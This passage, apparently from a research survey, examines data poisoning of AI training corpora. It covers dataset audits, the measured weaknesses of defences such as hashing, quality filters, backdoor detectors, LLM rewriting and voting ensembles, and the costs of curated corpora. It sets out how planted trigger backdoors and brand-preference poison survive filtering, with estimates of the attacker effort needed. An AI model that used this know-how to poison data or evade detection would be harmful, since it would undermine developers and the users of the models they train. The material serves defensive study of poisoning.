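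Cleaning a dataset also does not change models already trained on it. Stanford's report recommended that platforms stop distributing image generators trained on LAION-5B where feasible. The company Runway removed one of them, Stable Diffusion 1.5, from Hugging Face only around the time of the dataset's re-release, about eight months after its withdrawal, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024).

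Other datasets may list the same links. DataComp CommonPool, a list of 12.8 billion captioned images from 2023, comes from the same source as LAION-5B, and its makers say the two overlap substantially. A publisher who discovered poisoned examples would likewise depend on strangers to clean their copies, retrain their models and check related datasets.

### Wrong and missing labels

In *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025) inspected CommonPool. People had downloaded it and its smaller versions more than two million times. In April 2025, the team downloaded a random sample of 12.8 million entries, 0.1% of the whole. Software extracted any text from the images and flagged possible personal details in that text and in the captions. The researchers then checked the flagged entries by hand, because the software often mistook random digits for account numbers.

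The researchers found credit cards, driving licences, passports and birth certificates, including some belonging to children. They estimate that the full dataset contains at least 136,000 images of CVs from people they could find online. These figures are minimums, because the team searched mostly in English and software misses many personal details. Also, 21.4% of the links no longer worked, so the team could not see everything that someone who downloaded the dataset in 2023 might have trained on.

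CommonPool comes with labels that mark the position of each face so that the download tool can blur it. A face-detection program wrote these labels, and nobody checked them individually. The dataset's makers reported that the program found 90.5% of faces in a test, and that 75.9% of the areas it marked were faces. In a dataset this large, even a modest error rate leaves a very large number of people unprotected. Hong and colleagues estimate that the program missed real human faces in at least 100 million images. In one group of 139 images that showed a face and named someone together with their religion, ethnicity or sexual orientation, 20 (14%) had no face label.

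Labels that people write can be less accurate still. Mahari, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *The Data Provenance Initiative*, traced 1,858 datasets in 44 popular collections for fine-tuning. Working with legal experts, they looked for the licence that each dataset's creators had given it, and sorted the licences by whether they allowed commercial use, only non-commercial use or only academic use. They then compared their results with the licences listed on GitHub, Hugging Face and Papers with Code, a site that links research papers to their code and data:

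| Site | No licence listed | Same category as the auditors found | More permissive than the auditors found |
|---|---|---|---|
| GitHub | 72% | 43% | 29% |
| Hugging Face | 69% | 35% | 27% |
| Papers with Code | 70% | 54% | 16% |

The columns overlap because a missing licence counts as correct if the auditors also found none, and as too permissive if they found a restriction. The auditors were unable to find a licence for only 31% of the datasets, so these sites could have listed many of the licences they were missing. Hugging Face listed a licence for 569 datasets, but it was in the right category for only 260 of them (46%). Contributors had often applied the licence for a project's code to its data.

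Some of these judgments are debatable. The auditors counted OpenAI's terms of use as a non-commercial licence. Those terms forbid using its models' output to build competing models, but they may not bind someone who never agreed to them. The listings also date from 2023 and may have improved since. Longpre, Mahari and Chen (2024) later published the work in the peer-reviewed journal *Nature Machine Intelligence* as *A large-scale audit of dataset licensing and attribution in AI*.

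A correct licence doesn't make data safe, since a poisoner can choose any licence. But the licence is one of the easiest parts of a dataset's provenance to record, and the sites still often had it wrong. The origin of the text is harder to establish. Mahari and colleagues found that 7% of the datasets contained text from web pages that their makers had not identified, and that people often lost track of the original sources as they repackaged datasets into larger collections. Without knowing the source, a developer can't check whether a stranger could have edited the text.

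### Passwords and machine-written text in Common Crawl

Other audits have examined Common Crawl itself. Leon (2025), in *Research finds 12,000 'Live' API Keys and Passwords in DeepSeek's Training Data*, scanned all 2.67 billion web pages in the December 2024 snapshot. Leon works for Truffle Security, whose software searches for strings that look like passwords or keys and tries them on the service they belong to. The scan found 11,908 working credentials on 2.76 million pages, about one page in a thousand. Counting only credentials that worked should have kept false alarms low, but the scan would have missed credentials in formats that the software does not recognise or can't test.

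The evidence does not fully support the headline, because Leon scanned the raw archive and had no access to the data that DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, selected from it. Leon also suspects that models learn from such pages to write passwords into code, but did not test this.

Truffle Security got several thousand of the credentials cancelled by contacting the services involved. A cancelled credential is useless in every copy of the archive, even though the text remains. No similar step disables a poisoned document, which keeps its effect until the developer removes it.

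Text can also spread widely without an attacker. The scan found a single key for Walk Score, a service that websites can embed, 57,029 times across 1,871 subdomains. Anyone who could alter code or text that many sites reuse might reach thousands of pages with one change, although developers who remove repeated passages from training data would discard many of the copies.

In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Visokay, Pan and colleagues (2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from 71 Common Crawl snapshots between January 2019 and August 2026. They estimate that 24% of the pages with at least 500 characters of text in the latest snapshot contained text that a language model had written or edited.

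Software that detects such text makes many mistakes, so the team could not simply count the flagged pages. Suppose a detector flags a share *f* of all pages. If it catches a share *s* of the machine-written ones and wrongly flags a share *e* of the human-written ones, the true share of machine-written pages is

(*f* − *e*) ÷ (*s* − *e*).

For example, if *s* = 70%, *e* = 10% and a detector flags 22% of pages, the estimated true share is 20%. If it flags only 10%, every flag could be a false alarm. The team used a more elaborate version of this correction, with two detectors and different error rates for different kinds of page.

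To measure false alarms, the researchers ran the detectors on snapshots from before 2022, when almost no web text came from language models. The main detector wrongly flagged 4.5% of pages in English and 28.5% of pages that mixed English with another language, although the team had set it to flag only 1% of human text in standard tests. A commercial detector then checked 20,100 of the old pages and flagged two, neither of which the main detector had flagged. This suggests that the main detector's flags on old pages were mistakes.

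The share of machine-written text that the detectors catch is less certain. In one standard test, the main detector caught 72% of machine-written English texts but only 36% of those in other languages, and the non-English texts came from models of about 2023. The estimate of 32.8% for English-only pages is therefore more reliable than the 17.0% for pages without English. Both estimates are for the raw archive, and developers' filters may raise or lower the share of machine-written text in a finished corpus.

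The spread of machine-written text makes poisoning harder to spot, although the 24% figure does not measure poisoning itself, since such text may be accurate. In 2019, a fluent, machine-written article on an obscure website would have stood out to an auditor with a good detector. By August 2026, 27.5% of pages from the least-linked websites contained machine-written or machine-edited text, as did 11.6% of pages from the few hundred most-linked domains. A poisoner's pages on an obscure website would therefore be hidden among millions of others.

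### What an outside audit can't find

Each of these audits relied on a reference to check the data against. Thiel had databases of known images, Leon could try a password, and Visokay and colleagues had web pages from before the spread of language models. An auditor looking for new poison has no such reference. In the experiments by Souly and colleagues, each poisoned document contained its own string of random tokens, so the hash of one would not match the hash of another. A hash list can only block poisoned files that someone has already reported.

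Reading a sample doesn't solve the problem either. A 0.1% sample was large enough for Hong and colleagues to find identity documents because CommonPool contains so many. If it also contained 250 poisoned examples, the chance that a random sample of that size included none of them would be

(1 − 0.001)^250 ≈ 78%.

In the remaining cases, the auditor would usually have just one poisoned example among 12.8 million entries, and would have to recognise it.

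Outsiders can't inspect a private training corpus. Hong and colleagues could not establish whether any popular commercial model had trained on CommonPool, because companies often don't disclose their data. Testing the finished model is a poor substitute, because such tests can't reliably determine whether a particular record was in the training data, according to research cited in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025).

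The datasets with the worst public record are the ones outsiders could inspect. Stanford researchers could find the abuse images in LAION's data because it was open, while a company with the same images in a private collection would have faced no such report. Hong and colleagues worry that audits like theirs could encourage developers to disclose even less.

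## Tests of the methods for vetting data

An outside auditor sees only the published data, but a developer can also compare downloads with earlier copies, wait before using new text, rewrite documents, and examine the model after training. Researchers have tested several of these checks, usually one at a time and often on small models. The checks that give the strongest assurance tend to discard a lot of good data or need a lot of computing, while those practical for a whole pretraining corpus mostly miss well-written poison.

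### Comparing hashes

The earliest check compares hashes during the download. SHA-256, a common hash function, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and the user keeps a file only if its number matches the one the publisher recorded. Nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, so someone who buys an expired domain can't get a replacement picture past this check.

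A matching hash can't show that the original file was clean, and the published hashes also need protection. Carlini and colleagues stored backup copies of some datasets' hashes separately. They also recommend public logs of each publisher's releases, so that a compromised publisher could not secretly give different versions to different users.

Hashes take up little space. At 32 bytes each, the hashes for 5.5 billion images would fill about 176 gigabytes, while the images in LAION-5B take up several hundred terabytes. The main drawback of checking hashes is that it also rejects harmless data. Carlini's team had the original images of Conceptual Captions (CC-3M) from 2018 and downloaded the same links again in 2023. Of the 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes.

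A strict check would therefore have rejected 1.8 million images, or 62% of those still available. Almost all of them were probably harmless, since the team had searched for past attacks on this dataset and found little more than a squatter's advertisement.

A perceptual hash would still match most pictures that websites had only resized or recompressed. But a poisoner can adjust a picture until its perceptual hash matches that of the original, so Carlini and colleagues conclude that perceptual hashes would not meaningfully prevent the attack. For now, users of link lists must choose between losing much of the data and accepting changes they can't verify.

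### Waiting before publishing a snapshot

Hashes don't help against a malicious edit that was live when Wikipedia's software copied the page. To remove such edits, Carlini and colleagues propose that the curator copy each article, hold the copy back, and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in the meantime. The curator would ignore other people's later edits so that an attacker couldn't use the delay to make more changes.

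The team estimated from English Wikipedia's edit history that lengthening the wait from five minutes to one day would raise the share of vandalism that editors catch from 50% to 90%. A day's delay would hardly matter to a developer, as Olmo 3 trained on a copy of Wikipedia more than two years old. But no delay would remove a subtle falsehood that editors never notice.

Another option is to copy the articles in random order, so that an attacker can't predict when the software will reach a given page. If editors take an average time Δ to undo a bad edit and the whole snapshot takes time *T*, the chance that a bad edit misses the snapshot is roughly

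1 − Δ/*T*.

With an average of 2.5 hours and a snapshot spread over 24 hours, this gives about 90%, assuming the attacker does not restore the edit from another account. The 6.5% success rate for a well-timed edit under the old procedure is a deliberately low estimate, and the remaining 10% here is not, so the higher figure does not mean that random order would help attackers.

Both methods depend on editors who find and correct bad edits, so they offer less protection to articles that get little attention and to languages with few moderators. Most of the web has no such editors. Graf and colleagues suggest comparing successive crawls of the same page and treating newly added comments as riskier. They did not test this, and it would flag many harmless pages because active discussions constantly gain new comments.

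### Requiring several sources to agree

A developer who can't verify any single website could require the same data to appear on several. For example, Carlini and colleagues suggest trusting an image and its caption only if the pair appears on many different sites, which would force an attacker to poison many sites for each pair. They compare this to how blockchains reach consensus, and leave the details and testing to future work.

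How much work the rule would add for an attacker depends on whether the attacker can choose the sites. If the developer requires *m* sites to carry the same content, and an attempt to plant it on one site succeeds with probability *p*, an attacker who can post anywhere needs about *m*/*p* attempts for each example. Requiring five sites would raise the earlier estimate for planting 250 examples through comments from about 192,000 pages to 960,000, which automated posting software might still manage.

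The rule is much stronger if the attacker has to alter particular sites, such as three reference works that the developer has chosen. If the attempts are independent, they all succeed with probability *p*^*m*. For three sites, with *p* at the 6.5% estimated for Wikipedia, that is about 1 in 3,600.

The sites also have to be independent of one another. NewsGuard linked its test stories to 150 websites in the Pravda network, which a simple count could treat as 150 separate sources. A developer would need to find out who controls each site, and would have to count the sites before removing near-copies, because removing them deletes the evidence of agreement. The rule would also discard legitimate information that exists on only one website, which may include a local history or the manual for an obscure program.

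### Quality filters

After the data arrives, the developer filters it by content. For example, Dolma 3's filters keep a document only if it contains at least two very common English words, a language classifier rates it more than 65% likely to be English, and its quality score meets the minimum for its topic. In the test by Graf and colleagues, the document with the false comment about gravity in Australia scored about 300 times the minimum for its topic.

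Comparing the shares of poisoned and ordinary documents that pass a filter shows how much security it adds. The public code filter that accepted 93.6% of Poison Fountain's samples also accepted 95.0% of ordinary code. If 1% of the code had been poisoned before filtering, about 0.985% would have been poisoned afterwards. These filters cost little, and developers need them anyway to remove spam and broken pages, but they are almost useless against fluently written poison.

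A pipeline could better account for who wrote each part of a page. Graf and colleagues suggest filtering comments separately from the main text, or giving less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account. Discarding every comment would be simpler, but the developer would lose the useful answers in them.

### Detectors that use a trained model

Another way to check suspect data is to train a model on it and look for poisoned examples in the model's internal calculations. Each layer of a neural network turns an example into a list of numbers, called a representation. The network may classify both an ordinary picture of a bird and a picture of a plane with a trigger as "bird", but it reaches that answer in different ways, and the difference may be visible in the representations.

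Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for this difference as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the suspect data.
2. For each label, collect the representation *R*(*x*) of every example *x* and calculate their average.
3. Find the direction *v* in which the representations vary most.
4. Give each example an outlier score, ((*R*(*x*) − average) · *v*)², which measures how far it lies from the average in that direction.
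5. Remove the examples with the highest scores and train a new classifier from scratch.

The method relies on the network amplifying the trigger during training, which happens because the trigger predicts the label so well. The same calculation on the raw images did not separate the poisoned ones from the rest.

The team tested the method on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures with 5,000 for each of ten labels. As few as 250 poisoned pictures made a classifier give the attacker's chosen label to about 90% of test pictures with the trigger. The method removed many, and often all, of the poisoned pictures. After retraining, the classifier's error rate on pictures with the trigger was within one percentage point of a clean model's.

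In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) start in the same way but then split the representations for each label into two groups of similar examples. In tests on handwritten digits, traffic signs and film reviews, the poisoned examples fell into a different group from the clean ones more than 99% of the time.

The procedure always produces two groups, even when the data is clean, so the developer still has to decide whether one of them is poisoned. It is suspicious if one group is much smaller than the other or if the two are unusually far apart. A slower test is to train another model without the suspect group and use it to classify that group. If this model labels the supposed speed-limit signs as stop signs, someone has probably mislabelled them.

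Later tests were less encouraging. *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks* (2019), for instance, describes a test of spectral signatures on sets of 800 pictures, 100 of which were poisoned. The detector was set to flag 135 pictures per set, and in most sets it found none of the poisoned ones. Picking 135 pictures at random would have found about 17 poisoned ones. The researchers had also made the task easier by specifying which label the detector should examine.

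Activation clustering has similar trouble with some backdoors. It separates poisoned pictures poorly when the trigger is as subtle as a single pixel, according to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021). The method can also raise false alarms. In *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022), the separation scores for clean and backdoored sets overlapped, and many clean sets looked more suspicious than backdoored ones.

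These detectors would be hard to use on a pretraining corpus, for three reasons. They need labels to sort the examples into classes, and web text has none. They also need a model that has already trained on the suspect data, so a developer might have to pay for two full training runs. Finally, the poison may be far too rare. Tran and colleagues prove that their method can separate the two groups if

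(distance between the group averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

where ε is the poisoned share and σ² is an upper limit on how much either group varies in any direction. At a share of 5%, the averages must be about 11σ apart. At 0.00016%, the share in the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, they must be about 1,900σ apart. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so detection could succeed with less separation, but the guarantee weakens rapidly as the poison becomes rarer.

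Published tests have mostly used much larger shares of poisoned data. *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025), which applies the spectral signature method to models of program code, treats a 1% share as low, and every attack it tested succeeded completely at that share.

A detector can be useful even if most of its alarms are false. Suppose a corpus has 3.15 billion documents, 250 of them poisoned, and a detector catches 99% of the poisoned documents but wrongly flags 1% of the clean ones. It would flag about 31.5 million documents, of which only one in 127,000 would be poisoned. Nobody could prove an attack from such a list, but the developer could delete everything on it and lose only 1% of the corpus. It is harder to build a detector that catches 99% of an unfamiliar kind of poisoned document.

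### Rewriting documents with a language model

Some developers have a language model rephrase web pages into cleaner prose before training. This may also destroy poison, and the developer doesn't need to know which documents contain any. Graf and colleagues planted four kinds of poison in documents that had passed the quality filters, with 257 to 310 documents for each kind. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini rephrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia and then checked what remained:

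| Planted text | Share of documents in which it survived |
|---|---|
| Random characters after a trigger | 1.2% |
| A trigger followed by a repeat of the preceding question | 1.0% |
| A harmful answer after a trigger | 70.0% for the answer, 6.7% for the trigger |
| A claim that one brand or product is better than another | 65.3% |

Rewriting removed almost all the gibberish but kept about two-thirds of the brand claims, because a good paraphrase preserves a sentence's meaning. For 250 poisoned documents to remain after rewriting, an attacker would have to get about 21,000 past the earlier filters if they contained gibberish, but only about 380 if they contained brand claims.

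A single survival rate can mislead. Most of the harmful answers remained, but their triggers were usually gone, so a model trained on the rewritten text would have had little chance to learn the connection between the two. The researchers did not train any models on this text, so the effect on a finished model is unknown.

The test also covered only one rewriting model and one instruction. Asking the model to correct false claims as well as rephrase them might remove more of them, but the result would depend on how well the model could recognise false claims. Language models did poorly when Zhang and colleagues asked them to find the errors in Poison Fountain's text.

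Rewriting an entire corpus is expensive. The team rephrased paragraphs of about 300 tokens at most, so 5.9 trillion tokens would mean at least 20 billion paragraphs. Rewriting also makes the developer depend on the model that does it, which could add its own errors or biases to every document.

### Subliminal learning

Text written by a language model can also pass on traits that no reader would find in it. Cloud and colleagues reported this in 2025 and called it subliminal learning. In their experiments, they instructed a "teacher" model to love a certain animal and then had it write lists of numbers. They removed anything that was not a properly formatted list and fine-tuned a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student often named the teacher's, although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers.

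A filter that checks each example for harmful content would find none in such data. However, the effect seems to depend on the teacher and student starting from the same pretrained model. Draganov and colleagues point out that it fell almost to zero when Qwen, a Chinese model, trained on data from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A likely explanation is that two models with the same starting parameters store their traits in similar ways, so training one to imitate the other's numbers also shifts its preferences.

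Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found that the effect was fragile even when the base model was the same. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by leaving a model's original parameters unchanged and training a small add-on, whose size depends on a setting called the rank. The preference transferred most strongly at an intermediate rank, which varied by animal, and did not transfer at all when the researchers fine-tuned the whole model.

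The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction that a chatbot receives before a conversation. In one series, a Qwen model trained on numbers from a teacher model that favored wolves mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers with the system prompt used in training, and in 12.9% with no system prompt. Without this training, the model mentioned them in 8.9% of answers.

These results make subliminal learning an unreliable way to attack a pretraining corpus, where developers train the whole model and the text comes from many sources. It is a greater concern for someone who fine-tunes an open model on examples generated by a closely related model. Calling the effect a "LoRA artifact" may be an overstatement, since Cloud and colleagues found it reliably in OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

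A record of which model wrote each dataset would let a developer avoid the combination of writing model and trained model in which subliminal learning works best. But no filter is guaranteed to make outside examples safe. Draganov and colleagues report that some poisoned fine-tuning data survived all 11 data-level defences they tested, although most of those tests used datasets that were entirely poisoned.

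### Training many models and taking a vote

A developer can try to limit the harm from poisoned examples instead of finding them. *Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) describes a method that provably limits this harm. It splits the training data into *k* separate parts, trains one classifier on each part, and gives the answer that receives the most votes. A fixed rule assigns each example to a part based only on its content, so a poisoned example can affect just one of the *k* classifiers.

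Suppose 1,000 classifiers vote on a picture, with 621 choosing "cat", 300 choosing "dog" and the rest choosing something else. In the worst case for the developer, each poisoned example turns one "cat" vote into a "dog" vote and narrows the gap by two. The number of poisoned examples that can't change the result is therefore

(621 − 300) ÷ 2 = 160.5, rounded down to 160.

After 160 changed votes, "cat" still wins by 461 to 460. The proof holds whatever the poisoned examples look like, and the developer does not need to identify any of them. An altered example counts as two changes, because the attacker has removed one example and added another, so the guarantee for this vote covers only 80 altered examples. *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* (2023) explains that the method also works against backdoors, provided the trigger has no effect on a model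 trained on clean data.

The guarantee comes at the expense of accuracy, since each classifier sees only a small part of the data. Levine and Feizi measured this on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10. The last column gives the number of added or removed examples at which half the test pictures still have a correct answer with a guarantee:

| Dataset | Number of classifiers | Accuracy of a single classifier | Accuracy of the vote | Changes tolerated for half the pictures |
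|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,200 | 77.0% | 95.9% | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5% | 93.4% | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 | 50 | 56.4% | 70.2% | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2% | 55.7% | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2% | 44.5% | none, since under half the answers are correct |

The vote is much more accurate than the individual classifiers, but this makes up for the lost data only on the easier task. On CIFAR-10, a vote of fifty classifiers tolerated nine changes among 50,000 training images, and adding more classifiers reduced both accuracy and typical protection.

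A variant protects only against wrong labels but tolerates many more of them. On CIFAR-10, 1,000 classifiers reached 89.0% accuracy and tolerated 392 changed labels for half the test pictures. This was possible because only the labels were split up, so every classifier could learn from all the training pictures. However, the variant assumes the pictures are trustworthy, so it would not help against someone who replaces the pictures on an expired domain.

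*Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) refines the basic method by using each example in several classifiers in a structured way, which gives stronger guarantees. Further gains may be limited. According to *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022), voting schemes of this type come within a constant factor of the best possible defence if they use the most data-efficient learner, but this depends on a conjecture that nobody has proved in general.

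For a large language model, this guarantee would require an impractical number of models. Even if all *k* models agreed, it could cover at most *k*/2 changes, so protection against 250 added documents would take at least 500 models. Protection against 250 comments would take about 1,000, because each comment alters an existing page and counts as two changes.

If Olmo 3's 5.9 trillion tokens were split evenly among 1,000 models, each model would get 5.9 billion. By the common guideline of 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a model with about 295 million parameters, half the size of the smallest model in Souly's experiments. The developer would also have to run all 1,000 models for every answer.

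Voting is also harder to apply to text, because two language models will rarely write the same paragraph, while classifiers choose from a short list of labels. The models could vote on each token in turn, but then every token would need its own guarantee, and an attacker who changed one early token could alter everything after it. The method also requires each model's training to be exactly repeatable, which is easier to achieve with a small image classifier than with a training run across thousands of processors.

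### Checking the finished model

Testing the trained model is the developer's last chance to detect poisoning before release. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, group defences against poisoning by whether they act before, during or after training. Those that act after training try to recognise a poisoned model, spot inputs that contain a trigger, or restore normal behaviour. They typically need access to the model's internal workings and a small set of data known to be clean. The developer has that access, but a customer who uses the model through a website usually does not.

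Auditors can also look for poisoning by questioning the model. Draganov and colleagues asked a model directly about its preferences, had another language model interrogate it over several turns, and wrote the beginning of a revealing answer for it to complete. These audits sometimes detected poisoning that the checks on the data had missed, but they did worse when the behaviour appeared only in response to a trigger.

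The poisoned agents that Hu and colleagues trained issued the attacker's command in at most 0.06% of runs without the trigger. At that rate, an auditor would need about 1,700 runs on average to see the command once, and would then have to recognise it as suspicious. A model that always favours one brand is easier to catch, because any question about that brand might reveal it.

Audits cost little compared with pretraining, and they can find harmful behaviour regardless of how it arose. But they may not show which documents caused it. If further training doesn't remove the behaviour, the developer may have to clean the corpus without knowing what to look for, then retrain the model.

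A developer can check a model's answers as it produces them instead of trying to clear the model once and for all. Alber and colleagues proposed a method for medical language models that compares medical statements in an answer with a knowledge graph, a database of established relationships such as which drugs treat which diseases. The method treats a statement that matches nothing in the graph as suspect, whether the model learned it from poisoned data or an honest mistake, or made it up.

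This check doesn't require access to the training corpus or knowledge of any trigger, because it tests the harmful statement itself. It can check only statements that the graph covers, and it will flag new treatments as errors unless somebody keeps the graph current. The graph's sources also need vetting. The approach suits medicine, where experts already maintain large databases of accepted facts, much better than it suits opinions about car makers or a coding agent's commands.

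## Models trained on selected sources and what the selection costs

A developer who can't rely on these checks could decide in advance whose text to collect. Some would go further and argue that curated datasets from trusted sources may become essential:

1. Strangers can write to the public data that models learn from.
2. A small number of poisoned examples may be enough to change a model.
3. Inspection misses some of the poison.
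4. Retraining a poisoned model is expensive.
5. Therefore, developers need to control the data at its source.

All four premises are at least partly true. The conclusion also depends on how much ability a model loses when its developer leaves out most of the web, and on whether strangers can write to the chosen sources.

### How well the premises hold up

The best evidence is for public write access, which Carlini's team and Graf and colleagues measured on expired domains, Wikipedia and pages with comments, but there is no confirmed case of anyone changing a widely used model this way. If selecting sources costs a developer $10 million and a successful attack would do $500 million of damage, selection pays for itself only if it lowers the chance of one by at least two percentage points. Nobody knows that chance well enough to do this calculation with real numbers.

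The claim that a few examples are enough rests mainly on experiments in which 250 documents planted a simple backdoor at every model size tested. Draganov and colleagues found an exception, an attack that depended on the share of poisoned examples rather than their number. They instructed a "teacher" model to love a target, such as Catholicism or the United Kingdom, and to answer ordinary questions concisely. They then removed every answer that seemed to refer to the target and fine-tuned other models on the rest. Those models often came to favour the target too. A dataset with 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 worked as well as one with 4,000 out of 10,000.

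A likely reason is that a slight preference spread over thousands of ordinary answers has no trigger, so every clean answer dilutes it. The premise therefore holds for triggers and perhaps narrow subjects, but not for every kind of poison.

The same attack is good evidence that inspection can fail. In one poisoned example, the question is what an API is and the answer is "A software intermediary." A reviewer would find nothing wrong with it. The researchers also trained a classifier on labelled samples to distinguish clean answers from those written for each of four targets. It was right about 30% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. But these were fine-tuning datasets in which, by default, every example was poisoned, while poison hidden in a web corpus has to work in much smaller amounts.

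The computing time needed for retraining is easier to measure. Droste, Fitzek and colleagues (2026) report in *A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* that pretraining Soofi S, a model with about 30 billion parameters, took about 253,000 hours of processor time on Nvidia's B200 chips, or almost 29 years on a single chip. Developers who replace their models regularly can leave poisoned data out of the next model's training, but they do not always train that model from scratch. Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) describe in *Apertus 1.5* how a Swiss public project made its new models by continuing to train its old ones, so any backdoor in the old models would have been present in the new ones when their training began.

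### The Common Pile

Most of what researchers know about the drawbacks of selecting sources comes from projects that chose text for its licence, quality or subject. Their builders mainly wanted to avoid copyright disputes or train better models, and did not select sources to reduce the risk of poisoning.

The best-documented example is the Common Pile, about eight terabytes of text from 30 sources, including research papers, court decisions, patents, old books, program code and discussion forums. Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (*The Common Pile v0.1*, 2025) accepted only text in the public domain or under a licence that lets anyone use, change and share it for any purpose. They also rejected some well-known collections because they doubted that the text's owners had granted the licences. Licences granted by people who don't own the text are a common problem in datasets.

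Filtering and removing duplicates reduced the collection to 1.8 terabytes. To get a trillion training tokens out of it, the team repeated many of the better sources six times. It then trained Comma, a model with 7 billion parameters, and compared it with five models of the same size that had trained on a trillion tokens of unlicensed text. The first two columns of scores are averages calculated from the team's published results:

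| Model | Nine tests of knowledge and reasoning | Two coding tests | All eleven tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comma | 58.9 | 36.0 | 54.7 |
| OpenLLaMA | 59.8 | 30.8 | 54.5 |
| MPT | 59.7 | 30.3 | 54.3 |
| StableLM | 59.9 | 27.6 | 54.0 |
| LLaMA | 59.9 | 23.9 | 53.4 |
| RPJ-INCITE | 56.4 | 13.5 | 48.6 |

Comma has the highest overall average, but only because of its coding scores. On the other nine tests it is about one point behind four of the five models. It falls furthest behind on HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most sensible continuation of an everyday scene, where it scored 62.6 and the others scored between 70.3 and 77.6. Kandpal and colleagues point to research linking performance on this test to text from personal blogs and pages about hobbies and sports. The Common Pile has little of this text, so choosing text by licence also changed which subjects the model learned about.

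These rivals were already old when Comma appeared. Qwen3 8B, a newer model trained on 36 trillion tokens, averaged 71.3 on the same tests. The comparison shows how much more text a developer can use without the licence rule, but not how much the rule lowered Comma's scores, because Qwen3 was trained on 36 times as many tokens. To train a second version of Comma on two trillion tokens, the team had to go through the same mixture twice, with up to 16 passes over some sources. That version averaged 57.4, between Llama 2 (55.8) and DeepSeekLLM (58.8), both trained on the same number of tokens.

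### The same model on different data

Comparisons between finished models mix the effect of the data with differences in design and training. Kandpal and colleagues therefore also trained identical models with 1.7 billion parameters on 28 billion tokens from each of several datasets:

| Dataset | Kind of text | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| FineWeb | Web pages, carefully filtered | 43.7 |
| OSCAR | Web pages, lightly filtered | 40.9 |
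| Comma's training mixture | Openly licensed, from the Common Pile | 40.8 |
| The Pile | Many sources, partly unlicensed | 39.6 |
| Common Corpus | Openly licensed, many languages | 37.6 |
| Open License Corpus | Mostly openly licensed | 37.3 |
| KL3M | Almost entirely government documents | 36.2 |

The published averages are slightly higher than the mean of the seven test scores listed with them, but the gaps between datasets are almost the same either way.

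FineWeb's lead over OSCAR suggests that careful filtering of web pages raises scores by about three points, although the two datasets differ in other ways. The openly licensed mixture did about as well as lightly filtered web text and about three points worse than FineWeb. At this small scale, giving up unlicensed text lowered scores about as much as giving up good filtering. Common Corpus was at a disadvantage because the tests were in English. All the models were weak, scoring between 26.3 and 29.5 on MMLU, a broad exam with four choices per question, where guessing would score about 25.

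A longer comparison gave a more favourable result. In *MixtureVitae*, Nguyen, May and colleagues (2025) built a corpus of 211 billion tokens from openly licensed text, government documents and other material that they considered legally low-risk. They trained models with 1.7 billion parameters on 300 billion tokens from each dataset they compared. Their corpus produced better results than the other openly licensed ones, slightly better results than FineWeb-Edu, a subset of FineWeb chosen for educational value, and results close to DCLM's. Nemotron-CC-HQ, another filtered web dataset, did better than their corpus on average.

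Part of this success probably comes from exercises in mathematics, coding and reasoning that language models wrote or rewrote. A developer who uses this corpus therefore depends on those models as well as the original sources.

Developers can also select by subject. O'Brien and colleagues (2025) studied removing hazardous subjects from pretraining data, and Draganov and colleagues cite their work as evidence that such filtering can steer a model's alignment, or how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions. A subject filter would help against poisoning only if the attacker wrote about a forbidden subject. For example, a filter for dangerous biology would not remove a fake software update note or a comment that praises Citroën.

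### Larger selections and newer models

In a larger effort, *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025) gathered about two trillion tokens of openly licensed text in many languages, most of it in the public domain. The team trained two small models on it and compared them with others of similar size, though not trained with equal compute. Their 1.2-billion-parameter model nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B on a multilingual grammar test (79.7% against 79.9%). It scored 52.6% on choosing the right ending for a story and 54.1% on cause and effect, while Gemma scored over 59% on both. Both tests offer two answers per question, so guessing would score 50%. Langlais and colleagues say that their corpus is large enough only for small models.

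Two other projects use much more text by selecting less strictly. Soofi S trained on about 27 trillion tokens, including commercially licensed data. On average, it matched models with 14 to 27 billion parameters in English and German, and it beat both Olmo 3 32B and the larger version of Apertus 1.0. Its makers publish how much text came from each source. *Apertus* (2025) describes the first Apertus models, which trained on 15 trillion tokens of web text in 1,811 languages. Their developers removed pages whose owners had opted out of AI crawling, and applied those opt-outs to older crawls too. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that models with fully public data still trail the best models whose makers publish only the parameters.

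Neither approach does much to keep a poisoner out, because a website owner who wants AI companies to train on a page will not opt out.

### Whether a licence keeps strangers out

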